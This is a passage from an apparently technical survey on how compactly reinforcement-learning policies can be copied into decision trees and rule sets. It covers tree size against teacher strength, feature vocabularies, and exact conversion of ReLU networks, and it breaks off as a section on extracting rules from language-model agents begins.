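Trees that score higher in Pong have more nodes, but the steepest growth comes at different scores for the two extraction methods. VIPER's tree grows most for the last point, whereas DAgger's grows 27-fold before the last point and only slightly more than twofold for it. The large increase in VIPER's tree for the last point is therefore partly due to the extraction method.

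The first figure for VIPER, 31 nodes, may also be too high. That is the size of a full tree of depth 4, the lowest depth limit in the experiment, so a smaller tree might also have matched the opponent. If so, the increase in tree size from an even game to a perfect one would be greater than the 25-fold increase in the table.

Other tasks have no such slope. In cart-pole, a tree with three nodes already earns the maximum return, so a larger tree can't do better. When Ringer and Tokic pruned their trees, return generally declined as they removed leaves, but in most tasks there was a distinct size below which it fell sharply. In Acrobot, some pruning even raised the return above that of the unpruned tree. For many tasks, the size at which return starts to fall sharply is therefore a more useful measure than the number of leaves needed for each extra point.

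Concentrating on critical states also usually shrinks a tree less than it did in Pong, where VIPER's perfect tree was 90% smaller than DAgger's. *Interpretable Modeling of Deep Reinforcement Learning Driven Scheduling* (2024) applies a similar idea to a network that decides which computing job to run next. Its trees were at most 34% smaller than DAgger's on one recorded workload and at most 48% smaller on another. The paper attributes the larger reduction to the second system being idle more of the time. Jobs there waited less, so fewer scheduling decisions mattered.

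*Conservative Q-Improvement* (Roth, Topin and colleagues, 2019) trades tree size against return during training. The method learns a tree directly, without a teacher, and adds a test only if the expected gain in future reward exceeds a set threshold. A higher threshold gives a smaller tree but favours reward less. In a simulated task, the method matched or outperformed earlier tree learners with a smaller tree. Roth and colleagues attribute the size of the earlier trees to the goal of representing the value of every action accurately.

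### Two copies of the half-cheetah

Stronger teachers are harder to study, because few researchers have copied teachers of different strength on the same task. The half-cheetah allows a rough comparison between the tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted in 2018 and the one that Ringer and Tokic extracted in 2026:

| | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's return | 4,189 | 8,898 |
| Tree's return | 4,014 | 5,023 |
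| Retained return | 96% | 56% |
| Nodes | 9,757 | at most 2,047 |
| Leaves | 4,879 | at most 1,024 |

The newer tree gets a 25% higher return with about a fifth of the nodes, which is an improvement for anyone who wants a compact controller. But it keeps a much smaller share of its teacher's return, which suggests that the stronger teacher was harder to copy, or at least that 1,024 leaves were too few to copy it.

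The comparison can't show which of many differences was responsible. The teachers were trained with different algorithms, PPO in 2018 and SAC in 2026. Ringer and Tokic capped the size of their tree, while Bastani and colleagues reported a single tree without looking for the smallest one that performed well enough. The fitting procedures also differed, and the simulated runner may have changed between versions.

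If the two versions of the task are similar enough, we can still conclude that a return of 4,014 needs at most 1,024 leaves, so most of the 2018 tree's leaves were unnecessary for earning that return. They may still have been necessary for matching that teacher's particular movements.

Two lunar lander tasks from the 2026 study give a similar result. The teacher with a few discrete engine commands scored 149, and the teacher with continuous thrust scored 262. Their trees, both limited to 1,024 leaves, scored 233 and 236, a gap of 3 points compared with 113 between the teachers. This comparison isn't controlled either, since the two landers have different actions, but it suggests that a teacher's score can be a poor predictor of its tree's score.

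### Exceptions or erratic choices

There is a good argument that stronger agents should need larger trees. A Pong player can win some points by following the ball. To win every point, it may have to handle fast shots, awkward angles and balls near the edge, and the tree needs extra tests for each of these cases. Stronger players may also plan further ahead. In Dong and colleagues' one-variable task, each further step of lookahead can double the number of intervals a tree must separate.

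Better agents may instead need smaller trees, if further training makes their choices consistent. An undertrained network often chooses badly for no discernible reason. It may push left in one state and right in a nearly identical one because training has not yet corrected either choice. A tree that copies the network faithfully needs extra leaves to reproduce these inconsistencies.

The rate at which a tree agrees with its teacher doesn't show whether their disagreements are the teacher's mistakes or well-learned exceptions that the tree misses. Suppose 100 recorded states reach one leaf, and the teacher goes left in 80 of them and right in 20. The leaf outputs "left" and agrees with the teacher 80% of the time. The tree plays better than its teacher if the 20 were mistakes, but worse if they were well-learned exceptions, in which case only more leaves can recover the loss.

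Both arguments could also be right at different stages of training. The smallest faithful tree might shrink as the agent becomes less erratic, then grow again as it learns finer distinctions. A study that compared only a beginner with an expert could miss the turning point.

### Rules extracted during training

Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, extracted rules repeatedly while agents were still learning. They translated each state into statements such as "a requested shelf is two cells to the north", then used a program to search for the shortest set of rules that accounted for the agent's recorded actions. According to one rule, a warehouse robot moves forward if it is carrying nothing and a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north.

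They compared the rules with four measures:

| Measure | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Activation rate | Of the times the agent took an action, how often the rules also gave that action |
| Feature coverage | The share of all conditions in the rules that use a particular feature |
| Syntactic distance | How few complete sets of conditions two rule sets have in common |
| Semantic distance | How much the actions given by two rule sets differ in the same states |

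In the warehouse, two robots fetched requested shelves on an 11-by-10 grid. The overall activation rate rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% when the robots' return levelled off. The rate for picking up and putting down shelves rose substantially, while the rates for moving and turning barely changed. Veronese and colleagues suggest that movement is harder to describe because the robot can substitute one manoeuvre for another, such as three left turns for one right turn. Picking up a shelf has no substitute and is essential for earning reward.

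As the robots improved, conditions about requested shelves became more common in the rules, and conditions about the delivery point fell from 25% to 20% of the total.

The rising activation rate fits the argument that training makes behaviour more regular, but the support is modest. The first robots acted almost at random, and no short set of rules can predict random choices. The trend therefore compares skilled robots with near-random ones, and is little evidence of whether an excellent robot is easier to copy than a good one.

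Activation rate is also more lenient than fidelity, because these rules can give several actions for the same state. A rule set that always gave every action would score 100%. Veronese and colleagues describe the overall rate as a sum of the rates for separate actions, so it isn't strictly a share of all decisions. However the rate is interpreted, the final warehouse rules did not give most of the actions the robots took.

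The study does not plot the number of rules at each stage, even though the program looked for the shortest set. The final set for one warehouse robot had ten rules. Without the earlier counts, the better match could have come from more regular behaviour, a longer list of rules, or both.

In a driving task where a car crosses a busy intersection, the rules slowly approached their final form, and the actions they gave settled more steadily than their wording. In the multi-agent tasks, the distances between rule sets kept changing after the return had levelled off. Two agents that cooperated to guard a target ended up with rules that differed from each other nearly as much as from their opponent's, possibly because each agent covered a different location.

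Agents can perform equally well and still follow different rules. Mansour and colleagues describe a maze with two optimal policies, one of which needs a deeper tree than the other. Because equally capable agents can need trees of different sizes, any measurement of tree size at a given level of capability has to average over several agents.

### Regions inside the network

Another way to track complexity during training is to examine the regions, described earlier, in which the teacher's network follows a single linear formula. These networks consist of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports how often an agent's path crosses from one region into another, in experiments with four simulated robots and 18 network layouts of 32 to 192 units.

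For the half-cheetah, the researchers counted how many regions the finished agent's path would have crossed in earlier versions of the network. The count rose gradually by about 50% over training, as the agents went from untrained to an average return of about 3,900. A lunar lander showed a similar gradual rise. Along paths produced by random actions, the density of regions fell slightly, and along random straight lines it hardly changed.

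The networks thus gain some detail in the states that good agents visit, consistent with the argument from exceptions, but far less than one might expect from the improvement in performance. When the researchers followed each agent's own path instead, crossings rose quickly from near zero and then levelled off. Crossings per unit of path length fell, and the total rose largely because a running half-cheetah passes through a wider range of states than one that barely moves.

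A tree has to cover all the states the agent visits, so a wider range of states can require more leaves even if the policy is no more complex. But the number of region crossings is only a rough guide to the number of leaves, because two neighbouring regions may produce nearly the same torque, and one leaf can then cover both.

New networks trained to imitate a trained half-cheetah agent did not show the same general rise in density, and they had significantly fewer crossings and a lower density than the originals. Some of the original networks' structure may therefore be left over from how they learned and not needed for running well. However, the imitators also followed shorter paths, which may mean that they ran less well, and the researchers suggest that different starting weights may have contributed to the results.

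### A tree that outscored its teacher

The most striking support for the regularity argument comes from the lunar lander with discrete commands, where the tree beat its teacher by 84 points (the standard deviations were 58 for the tree and 34 for the teacher). Ringer and Tokic tentatively suggest that the teacher was overfitted and that the simpler policy generalised better. If so, most of the 20 minority choices in the example of the leaf with 100 states would be mistakes.

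Randomness may also have lowered the teacher's score, as in the earlier power-grid example. PPO trains a network to give each action a probability, and the teacher may have drawn its actions from those probabilities during the test. Retesting the network using only its most probable action in each state would show how much of the 84-point gap comes from this randomness.

In either case, the lander's teacher was far from the best available, since the teacher with continuous thrust scored 262. The power-grid teacher could also have improved. By contrast, Ringer and Tokic's copies of the strong half-cheetah and Walker2d teachers earned only about half of their teachers' return. These cases fit the idea that a small tree removes a mediocre teacher's errors but also removes an excellent teacher's useful exceptions. But half-cheetah and Walker2d also have more variables and joints than the lander,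 so the pattern may have nothing to do with the teacher's skill.

### Looking further ahead in chess

None of these experiments separates planning ahead from other kinds of skill. Chess endgames can, because the number of moves to look ahead can increase while the board and rules stay the same. Quinlan (1983), in *Learning Efficient Classification Procedures and Their Application to Chess End Games*, used an algorithm to learn decision trees for positions in which one side is lost within two plies (single moves by one player), and then within three.

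The trees classify positions rather than choose moves, so their size reflects how hard it is to recognise a consequence, which is only part of playing well. Two depths are also too few to show whether size grows by a fixed amount or a fixed factor with each added ply. Finally, the trees test prepared attributes, and one such as "the rook can capture the knight safely" already contains a move of lookahead. With well-chosen attributes, the node count can therefore leave out much of the extra foresight. A fair test would keep the attributes fixed while adding plies.

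### Why exact conversion gives a loose ceiling

One might hope to avoid experiments by converting each teacher into a tree exactly and counting the leaves. Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, shows that such trees exist, and *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves it formally for every feedforward ReLU network. The conversion works as follows:

1. Take the first ReLU unit and test whether its weighted sum of the state variables is positive.
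2. On each branch, replace the unit by its now known behaviour, which is either zero or the weighted sum itself.
3. Continue with the next unit. Its input is again a weighted sum of the state variables, so each test is oblique.
4. When the behaviour of every unit is known, the outputs are simple linear formulas. Compare them to find the highest, and write that action in the leaf.

*Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) uses this kind of conversion to turn small, single-output policy networks into oblique trees, and proves that each tree always gives the same output as its network.

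If each unit can be on or off independently, T units allow up to 2^T regions, an upper limit that *Uncertainty Quantification for Sparse Deep Learning* (2020) cites from earlier work. For 30 units, this limit is more than a billion. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) shows that exponential size is possible, because M units are enough to represent an oblique tree with 2^M leaves.

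Many combinations of units can never occur, since the state that would switch one unit on may always switch another off. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, check for this before they create a branch. This is the conversion into a soft decision tree mentioned earlier, whose size grows polynomially with the width of the network's layers. (Despite the name, each test in these trees leads to one definite branch.)

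The polynomial can still be enormous. Leaving out constants and a factor for the number of actions, the bound of Chang and colleagues multiplies together one term for each hidden layer:

wᵈ / d!

Here w is the width of the layer and d is the number of state variables. For two layers of 64 units, the product is about 4 million with two state variables, as in mountain car, and about 2 × 10³² with 17. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, trees also grew faster with network size for cart-pole than for mountain car, which they attribute to cart-pole having four state variables rather than two.

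Even a perfect leaf count would be a poor measure of how many rules the policy needs. Chang and colleagues illustrate their method with a tiny network that has one hidden unit and three possible actions. The hidden unit outputs a state variable x when x is positive and zero otherwise. The network's three outputs are 0.001, 0 and the hidden unit's value, and it picks the action with the highest output. The exact tree first tests whether x is positive and picks action 1 if it isn't. If it is, the tree tests whether x is above 0.001, then picks action 3 if so and action 1 if not. This tree has three leaves, but the second test alone would give the same actions with two.

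That tree has three leaves, but the policy needs only two, one for action 3 when x is above 0.001 and one for action 1 otherwise. The extra leaf exists because the unit's behaviour changes at zero, even though the action does not. Merging neighbouring leaves would not remove it, because the two leaves for action 1 are under different tests. A large network can have this redundancy at a huge number of boundaries. The exact tree also reproduces the network in states the agent never visits and in states where the action does not affect the return.

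The upper limit on tree size depends on the network's layout and hardly at all on how well it performs. An untrained network has the same limit as an expert network with the same layers, and training barely changed the number of regions along random lines in the half-cheetah experiments. Larger networks, including language models, have higher limits, but this doesn't show that their policies need more rules. The limit applies only to oblique trees. If the state variables are continuous, an axis-aligned tree can't reproduce a slanted boundary exactly with any finite number of leaves.

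### More tasks

When capability means handling more separate tasks, the rules grow at most in proportion to the number of tasks, provided the agent can tell which task it faces. Suppose there are 100 tasks and a tree with 30 leaves is enough for each. One tree can first identify the task and then use the right subtree. It has 3,000 leaves, and identifying the task adds at most seven tests to a decision.

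The tasks may also share rules. *1-2-3-Go! Policy Synthesis for Parameterized Markov Decision Processes* (2024) relies on this for families of tasks that differ only in a parameter, such as the number of positions a variable can take. Its method learns a tree from optimal policies for small members of the family and applies it to larger ones. A rule such as "choose b if x is above 0, otherwise choose a" has two leaves whether x has ten possible values or ten million, so an agent that masters a thousand members of such a family may need no more rules than an agent that masters one.

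The warehouse experiment shows that sharing rules has limits. Veronese and colleagues compared rules from the small warehouse with agents' behaviour in harder versions, some with a larger grid and 80 shelves instead of 32. The activation rate generally fell, most of all on the larger grid, but stayed fairly high for loading shelves. Changing the size of the playing area made less difference in the game about guarding a target. Rules about the essential steps of a task seem to transfer better than rules about moving around.

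An agent that takes several actions at once can need a larger rule set than one that takes them in turn. Suppose a robot has to steer and operate an arm in the same step, and each task needs its own 30-leaf tree. A single tree that names both actions may need 30 × 30 = 900 leaves. Two separate trees need only 60 in total, provided that neither choice depends on the other. If the choices interact, separate trees need extra tests to coordinate them, which can cancel much of the reduction in size.

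### A controlled test of teacher strength

No controlled study of teacher strength has turned up, and the work of Veronese and colleagues is the only one found that extracts rules at successive stages of training. Such an experiment would be fairly simple to run:

1. Choose a task with plenty of room for improvement. Pong is unsuitable because its score stops at 21, while the half-cheetah would do well.
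2. Train ten networks with the same layout and algorithm from different random starts. Save each one when its return first reaches 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000.
3. Make every saved teacher deterministic, so that a tree gains nothing just by removing randomness.
4. Fit trees to each teacher with limits from 16 to 16,384 leaves, doubling each time. Use the same extraction method, features and number of labelled states throughout, then prune the trees.
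5. Find the smallest tree that meets each target, and test it on new episodes.

Four skill levels, ten networks and 11 size limits give 440 trees, far fewer than the 40,000 copies made by Kohler and colleagues.

The choice of target matters as much as the rest of the design. If every tree must reach a return of 3,800, a tree copied from the 8,000-point teacher can lose more than half of its teacher's return, while one copied from the 4,000-point teacher can lose only 5%. If every tree must instead retain 95% of its teacher's return, the tree copied from the stronger teacher must reach 7,600. This is why the half-cheetah comparison gave opposite impressions. The experiment should report results for both targets, along with fidelity on the states that the trees themselves visit.

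Later versions of a network have trained longer and also tend to earn higher returns, so the experiment also needs to compare networks that trained for the same time but reached different returns. If better play requires more exceptions, the number of leaves needed to retain 95% of the teacher's return should rise with that return in both comparisons. If training mainly removes erratic choices, the number should stay level or fall. A fall followed by a rise would mean that both effects occur, and the low point would mark the return above which further improvement makes the rules longer.

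## Vocabulary: when better features shrink the tree

The size of a tree depends on which tests it may use. In a game where a paddle should move up whenever the ball is above it, and the ball and paddle can each be in one of 20 rows, an exact tree that tests one position at a time needs 39 leaves. Each of the 20 states in which the ball and paddle are level needs its own leaf, because a leaf that holds both "ball 5, paddle 5" and "ball 9, paddle 9" also holds "ball 9, paddle 5", where the paddle should move up. By the same argument, each of the 19 states in which the ball is exactly one row above the paddle needs its own leaf. With 200 rows, the tree needs 399 leaves. If the tree may test the difference between the two positions, it needs only two leaves for any number of rows.

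The policy and the state dimension are the same in both cases, and only the vocabulary differs.

### Fifty features for a drone

Farooq and Iqbal measured the effect of vocabulary on their team of five drones. They kept the depth of the trees at 15 and changed what the trees could test. The 14 raw observations cover a drone's position and velocity, whether it can see a target within two cells, and how many neighbours it has. They then added 50 hand-designed features in three groups:

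| Features available | Agreement | Gain in points | Disagreement left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 raw observations | 78.2% | | 21.8% |
| plus 15 spatial features, such as distance to the nearest target | 89.4% | 11.2 | 10.6% |
| plus 20 communication features, such as messages received | 94.7% | 5.3 | 5.3% |
| plus 15 task features, such as time remaining | 97.9% | 3.2 | 2.1% |

Each group of features adds fewer percentage points of agreement than the one before, but it removes at least half of the remaining disagreements, and the last group removes 60% of them. The features also allow smaller trees. With all 50 features, a tree of depth 10, which has at most 1,024 leaves, agreed with its network 91.2% of the time. A tree of depth 15 on the raw observations can have up to 32,768 leaves, but it agreed only 78.2% of the time.

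Some of the gain comes from new information rather than from expressing known quantities more conveniently. The networks receive messages from other drones, which the 14 raw observations don't include. A tree without the messages can't reproduce a choice that depends on one, however many leaves it has. The experiment doesn't separate these two sources of gain. The gain credited to each group also depends on the order in which Farooq and Iqbal added the groups.

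The finished trees used between 32 and 38 of the 50 features. Distance to the nearest target appeared in 18% of tests, the number of drones in communication range in 12%, and distance to the boundary in 9%.

### Tests that combine variables

Oblique tests enlarge the vocabulary without anyone designing features. A single oblique test can decide the 21-way majority vote for which an ordinary tree needs 705,432 leaves, and the maze theorem also relies on such tests. Good weights are hard to find, however. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, avoided most of the search by allowing only differences between two variables. Their method, INTERPRETER, calculates every such difference in advance, adds the results to each recorded state, and runs CART as usual. In an Atari game described by object positions, a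 test on a difference can check whether the ball is above the paddle. If the state includes an object's previous position, a difference can also give its speed.

Trees with difference tests matched or beat their teachers on six of eight Atari games using at most 64 nodes, and 16 nodes were enough for Asterix, Pong and Space Invaders. Trees without difference tests performed much worse than their teachers. That gap is presumably limited to small trees, since VIPER's axis-aligned tree for Pong played perfectly with 769 nodes.

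The 2024 experiments also cast doubt on one of VIPER's advantages. On Pong, trees fitted with and without VIPER's weighting scored about the same for a given number of nodes, whereas Bastani and colleagues had found a tenfold difference in size. Kohler and colleagues list their use of oblique tests as one possible reason. If they are right, some of the nodes that the weighting saved in 2018 were needed only because the vocabulary was poor.

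Difference tests compare pairs of variables, so the number of possible tests grows with the square of the number of variables. Seaquest has 172 variables in this version, which gives 14,706 differences. The fitting program ran out of memory on some of the larger games. Kohler and colleagues then removed variables that never change during play, such as the position of a fixed ladder. This left Seaquest with 54 variables and 1,431 differences, and scores on the Atari games improved substantially.

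Even with better features, no 64-node tree matched its teacher on Tennis or on the simulated runner Walker2d. The half-cheetah trees did match their teachers with about 32 leaves. This is hard to reconcile with Ringer and Tokic's result, in which a tree with up to 1,024 leaves retained 56% of its teacher's performance. Better tests may explain some of the difference, but the two studies also used different teachers.

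More recent work allows arbitrary weights. Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, extract rules for continuous actions as follows:

1. Record states the teacher visits, add some noise to them, and ask the teacher for its action in each.
2. To split a node, try many random oblique tests and refine the best one.
3. In each leaf, fit a linear formula for the action instead of a single fixed value, and drop variables that hardly affect it.
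4. Merge neighbouring leaves wherever one formula fits both.

For mountain car, the result is two rules. Let x be the car's position and v its velocity, both rescaled to the range 0 to 1. The acceleration is 0.8x + 0.4 if any of three conditions holds, and 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9 otherwise. The rules perform as well as the original network.

Counting only the two rules understates how much there is to read. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues use a stricter count, which adds the five weights in the three conditions, the six references to conditions in the two rules, and the five numbers in the formulas, for a total size of 16. An oblique test therefore adds to the size for every variable it weighs. The count is less fair to ordinary trees, because each leaf adds the number of state variables plus the leaf's depth. In a task with 17 variables, a balanced tree with eight leaves would have a size of 8 × (17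 + 3) = 160, although it has only seven tests of one variable each.

By this count, ORCAID's rules were much smaller than ordinary trees on eight of nine control tasks. On the ninth, half-cheetah, the tree was smaller but performed far worse. Cubist, an older rule learner, came close to ORCAID's returns on most tasks but produced larger models. Nobody has tested whether people find the oblique rules easier to read. Six language models rated the rules and trees for interpretability on a scale from 1 to 5. On mountain car, the oblique rules scored 4.3 and the ordinary tree 2.1. On hopper and half-cheetah, the two hardest tasks, the ordinary trees scored slightly higher. The largest task had 17 state variables, and Lopez-Miguel and colleagues expect that larger tasks may require reducing the number of variables first.

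### Programs with built-in controllers

A vocabulary can also contain whole procedures. Engineers often hold a quantity at a target value with a PID controller, which multiplies the current error, the sum of recent errors, and the error's rate of change by separate constants and adds the results. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, built a language of if-then choices between such controllers and searched it for programs that imitate a neural network driving a simulated racing car.

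The car has 29 sensors, and the program found for controlling acceleration uses two of them. If the car is within 0.001 of the centre line, the program aims for an engine speed of 0.44 on the sensor's scale; otherwise, it aims for 0.40. Both branches use the same three multipliers. An ordinary tree would need a separate leaf for each level of acceleration it could produce.

Verma and colleagues also removed parts of the language to find out which ones mattered. These are the average lap times in minutes and seconds:

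| Driver | Easier track | Harder track |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0:54 | 1:50 |
| Program with controllers and if-then choices | 1:02 | 2:39 |
| Program with controllers only | 1:02 | 2:45 |
| Program in the general language, without the controller template | no lap | no lap |

Removing the if-then choices barely slowed the car on the easier track and added six seconds on the harder one. Without the template, twelve hours of search produced no program that could finish a lap. The driving therefore depended mostly on the controllers, which the language's designers supplied, and very little on the if-then choices.

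The programs also finished four tracks they had never seen, while the networks crashed on all of them. Much of this advantage seems to have come from caution rather than from the language. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) suggested that the programs succeeded because they drove slowly. They trained new networks with half the reward for speed. Of 30 networks, 13 learned the easier training track, and about seven in ten of those finished each of two new tracks. Only four of 15 learned the harder training track, but all four finished both of the new tracks they were tested on.

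The same study has better evidence that vocabulary matters. In Karel, a robot moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. Programs for Karel read only a few facts, such as whether the cell ahead is clear, while some earlier networks received the whole grid. Those networks learned several tasks on grids of up to 12 × 12 but scored almost nothing on 100 × 100. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the same few facts as the programs, plus its own last action. It scored perfectly on four of the five tasks, even on the large grids. Good features helped the network at least as much as they had helped the programs.

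### Rules about objects and relations

The rule "head for the nearest target" is the same length for three targets or three hundred, because it refers to a relation and not to particular objects. A tree that compares two distances at a time grows with the number of targets. Every target except the nearest must turn out farther in at least one comparison, so with k targets each path contains at least k − 1 tests, and the tree has at least 2^(k − 1) leaves. This means at least 16 leaves for five targets, 512 for ten and 524,288 for twenty. The relation shortens the written rule, but someone following it by hand still makes k − 1 comparisons.

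Several of the drone features are relations of this kind. But a constant length doesn't guarantee constant fidelity. The warehouse rules of Veronese and colleagues also referred to relations, but they generally described the robots less well in a larger warehouse.

Rajabpour and colleagues tested a policy whose length stays constant as the grid grows. The task is to find a short route across a grid with few walls, where following a wall no longer works and the agent has to remember where it has been. They used FunSearch, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score well. After 21 rounds it had produced breadth-first search, a standard algorithm that takes the first cell from a queue, adds any unvisited neighbours to the end, and repeats this until it reaches the goal. The same program earned a perfect score on 20 × 20 grids and on 100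 × 100 grids, which have 25 times as many cells. Neural networks with a built-in memory averaged about a tenth of the possible score on both.

The program came from a single run and assumes that the agent can jump between distant cells as the queue requires, which a walking robot can't do. The experiment shows that a language with loops and queues can express a short policy for grids of any size, but because it used no teacher, it doesn't show that such a policy can be extracted from a trained network.

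### When a network already contains a small tree

Each addition to the vocabulary also enlarges the number of trees an algorithm has to search. Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, proves that a network's internal activity can guide the search if two conditions hold. The theorem concerns networks that answer yes or no from d yes-no variables:

1. The network gives exactly the same answers as some decision tree with s nodes and depth r. Nobody needs to know the tree in advance.
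2. The tree's intermediate quantities can be read linearly from the network's activations, the numbers that its internal units produce.

Each node of the tree has one intermediate quantity, which equals 1 if the state reaches that node and 0 otherwise. Suppose a robot stops if its battery is low, and otherwise stops only if there is an obstacle ahead. The tree has two tests and three leaves, so there are five quantities. The one for the top node is always 1. The others stand for "battery low", "battery not low", "battery not low and obstacle ahead" and "battery not low and no obstacle ahead". The second condition requires each quantity to equal a weighted sum of the activations in every state, with its own fixed weights, none of them too large.

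The algorithm builds paths one test at a time. For each candidate path, it runs a linear probe to check whether a weighted sum of activations matches the path's quantity on sample states. It keeps only the paths that pass, then assembles a tree from them. With 100 variables there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ combinations of ten tests, but extending a path by one test takes at most 200 probes.

If all states are equally likely, the running time grows polynomially with the number of variables, the size of the tree, the number of activations and a few other quantities. For any other distribution of states, the bound also includes a factor that grows like 2^r, where r is the tree's depth. This factor is about a thousand at depth 10 and a billion at depth 30. A trained agent visits some states far more often than others, so the slower bound applies to its policy. The extracted tree is no larger than the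 hidden one. By contrast, the fastest known method for learning trees from examples alone may return a much larger tree than necessary. In experiments, Boix-Adserà also recovered trees from networks he had trained to compute a tree.

If the first condition fails, as it does for a network that computes the majority vote, there is no small tree to recover. Boix-Adserà accepts that networks learn functions with no small tree and suggests extracting richer kinds of model from such networks. If the second condition fails, a small tree may exist, but the theorem no longer guarantees that the algorithm will find it.

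Whether the first condition holds depends on the vocabulary, meaning the variables the tree can test. If the tree can test "most of the 21 variables are yes" directly, it needs only two leaves to represent the majority vote. Adding the right variable could therefore shrink almost any extracted tree, and the network's own activations are an obvious place to look for such a variable.

### Short trees over unreadable terms

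*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) takes this approach to the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. It extends SILVER, a 2025 framework for simpler tasks. An image-processing network compresses four consecutive screens of 84 × 84 pixels into 16 numbers, and the tree tests those numbers. On one path, the agent takes action 7 if feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, feature 4 is at most 2,304.729 and feature 2 is at most 6,694.608. The tree scored slightly higher than its teacher. *ReShap*, a later paper with two of the same authors, gives similar paths, such as one with feature 13 above 0.81, feature 7 at most 1.97 and feature 11 at most 20.08. Its full trees kept almost all of their teachers' return on Ms. Pac-Man, and 99% and 103% on Road Runner.

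Both papers acknowledge that the features have no clear meaning. The numbering also doesn't carry over between networks, so someone who worked out what feature 12 responds to in one network would have to start again with the next. The two Ms. Pac-Man trees copy agents trained with the same algorithm, but one first tests feature 12 against a threshold in the thousands and the other first tests feature 13 against 0.81.

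Both papers also tested whether people could use the trees, with 30 participants in the first and 50 in the second. Participants received the feature values for a game state and had to work out the tree's action. They could answer every question correctly by comparing numbers, without knowing what feature 12 is. (The questions printed in *ReShap* use features 2, 4 and 12 with values mostly in the thousands, so they appear to be about the earlier paper's tree.) The features in *ReShap*'s lunar lander trees have a clear physical meaning, so a reader can also judge whether a rule is sensible. For example, one path fires the main engine if the craft is falling faster than 0.1 and its angular velocity is at most 0.02. The lander trees kept only 46% to 82% of their teachers' return, although the lander and the Atari games are too different for a fair comparison.

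One objection to trees over learned features is that extraction has moved the complexity from the rules into the terms. One response is to include the definitions of those terms when measuring the tree's size. For example, each test could count as two entries (a variable and a threshold), each leaf as one, and each definition as the number of entries needed to calculate its term from quantities a reader can observe. Each definition would count once, however often the tree uses it.

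*ReShap* prints the Ms. Pac-Man tree cut to depth 3, with at most seven tests and eight leaves, or 22 entries. The tree's 16 features come from a standard image encoder, which usually has about 128,000 parameters. The drone tree has about 1,800 tests and 1,801 leaves, or 5,401 entries. Most of its features have short definitions, such as a squared distance, so ten entries each is a reasonable allowance. The exception is a feature that measures how much attention a drone's network gives to its neighbours' messages, which Farooq and Iqbal had to extract from the network as a table with 20 × 128 = 2,560 entries.

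| | Ms. Pac-Man tree | Drone tree |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 22 | about 5,400 |
| Definitions | about 128,000 | about 3,100 |
| Total | about 128,000 | about 8,500 |

The Ms. Pac-Man tree is about 245 times smaller than the drone tree if only the rules are counted, but about 15 times larger if definitions are included. Counting definitions also makes it possible to see which terms add a lot of size for little use. The attention table makes up 30% of the drone tree's total, but attention features appear in fewer than 3% of its tests. Difference tests and PID controllers add little size, since "ball minus paddle" takes one subtraction to define and a controller takes a few lines.

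The comparison puts the Ms. Pac-Man tree at somewhat of a disadvantage because it starts from pixels, while the drone study starts from known positions. The Ms. Pac-Man encoder presumably has to locate the ghosts and the walls as part of its task.

A more basic reply is that people also rely on concepts they can't define. Few drivers could write down what makes something a pedestrian, but "brake if a pedestrian is ahead" is a clear rule because drivers recognise pedestrians and nearly always agree about them. On this view, a term needs no definition if people can apply it. Researchers can test this by showing people a set of game screens, asking whether the term applies to each, and comparing their answers with the network's. "A ghost is close" would probably pass this test, while "feature 12 is above 14,173" would almost certainly fail.

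The reply works for human readers but not for software that must prove properties of the tree. Farooq and Iqbal's translator accepted only tests it could reduce to whole-number calculations on the drones' state, so the attention feature needed its table. A proof about what the Ms. Pac-Man tree does on a given screen would have to cover the image encoder too, and avoiding proofs about large networks was one reason to extract a tree. Concepts that a language model judges, such as whether a message is polite, have the same limitation. People can check individual cases, but a solver has no definition to work with.

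## Language-model agents: what has been extracted so far

Few of the measurements from control tasks and games carry over to language-model agents that work by producing text, such as those that write software or answer customers. A cart-pole state is always four numbers, whereas the state of a language-model agent is the whole transcript so far, including its instructions, every command it has issued and every reply. This transcript grows with each step, so the state has no fixed dimension. Even at a fixed length of 1,000 tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads), a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5,000 states.

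The lack of fixed variables is a bigger obstacle than the number of states. A cart-pole tree can test the pole's angle because the angle is always the third number. In a transcript, a customer's refusal of a refund might come in the tenth message or the ninetieth, in any wording, so a test on the 412th token would be useless. Someone has to decide which facts count as variables, and then a person or a program has to find them in the text. That program is usually another language model, so some of the complexity moves from the rules into the variables they test, as it did with the learned features for Atari.

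Open-ended actions make fidelity harder to define. Two emails can make the same request in different words, and an exact comparison would count them as a disagreement. Many language models also choose their words partly at random, so an agent may respond differently when it gets the same transcript twice. Researchers therefore sort actions into categories before comparing them, and coarser categories make agreement more likely.

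Published extractions also differ in how much behaviour they cover. A narrow rule predicts one fixed decision, such as whether a model will label a message as spam. A strategy summary shows the usual order of an agent's steps, with many different actions merged into each category. A policy copy supplies, for every state the agent can reach, an action that a program could carry out in the agent's place. The trees for cart-pole and Pong are policy copies. (Rules that restrict what an agent may do are a separate matter, because they need not describe what it would have done.)

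### Rules for a single decision

The most detailed measurements come from classifiers. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *J-Miner*, trained small language models to sort texts into classes and then extracted rules from them. Their main model was Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has 0.8 billion parameters. The method works as follows:

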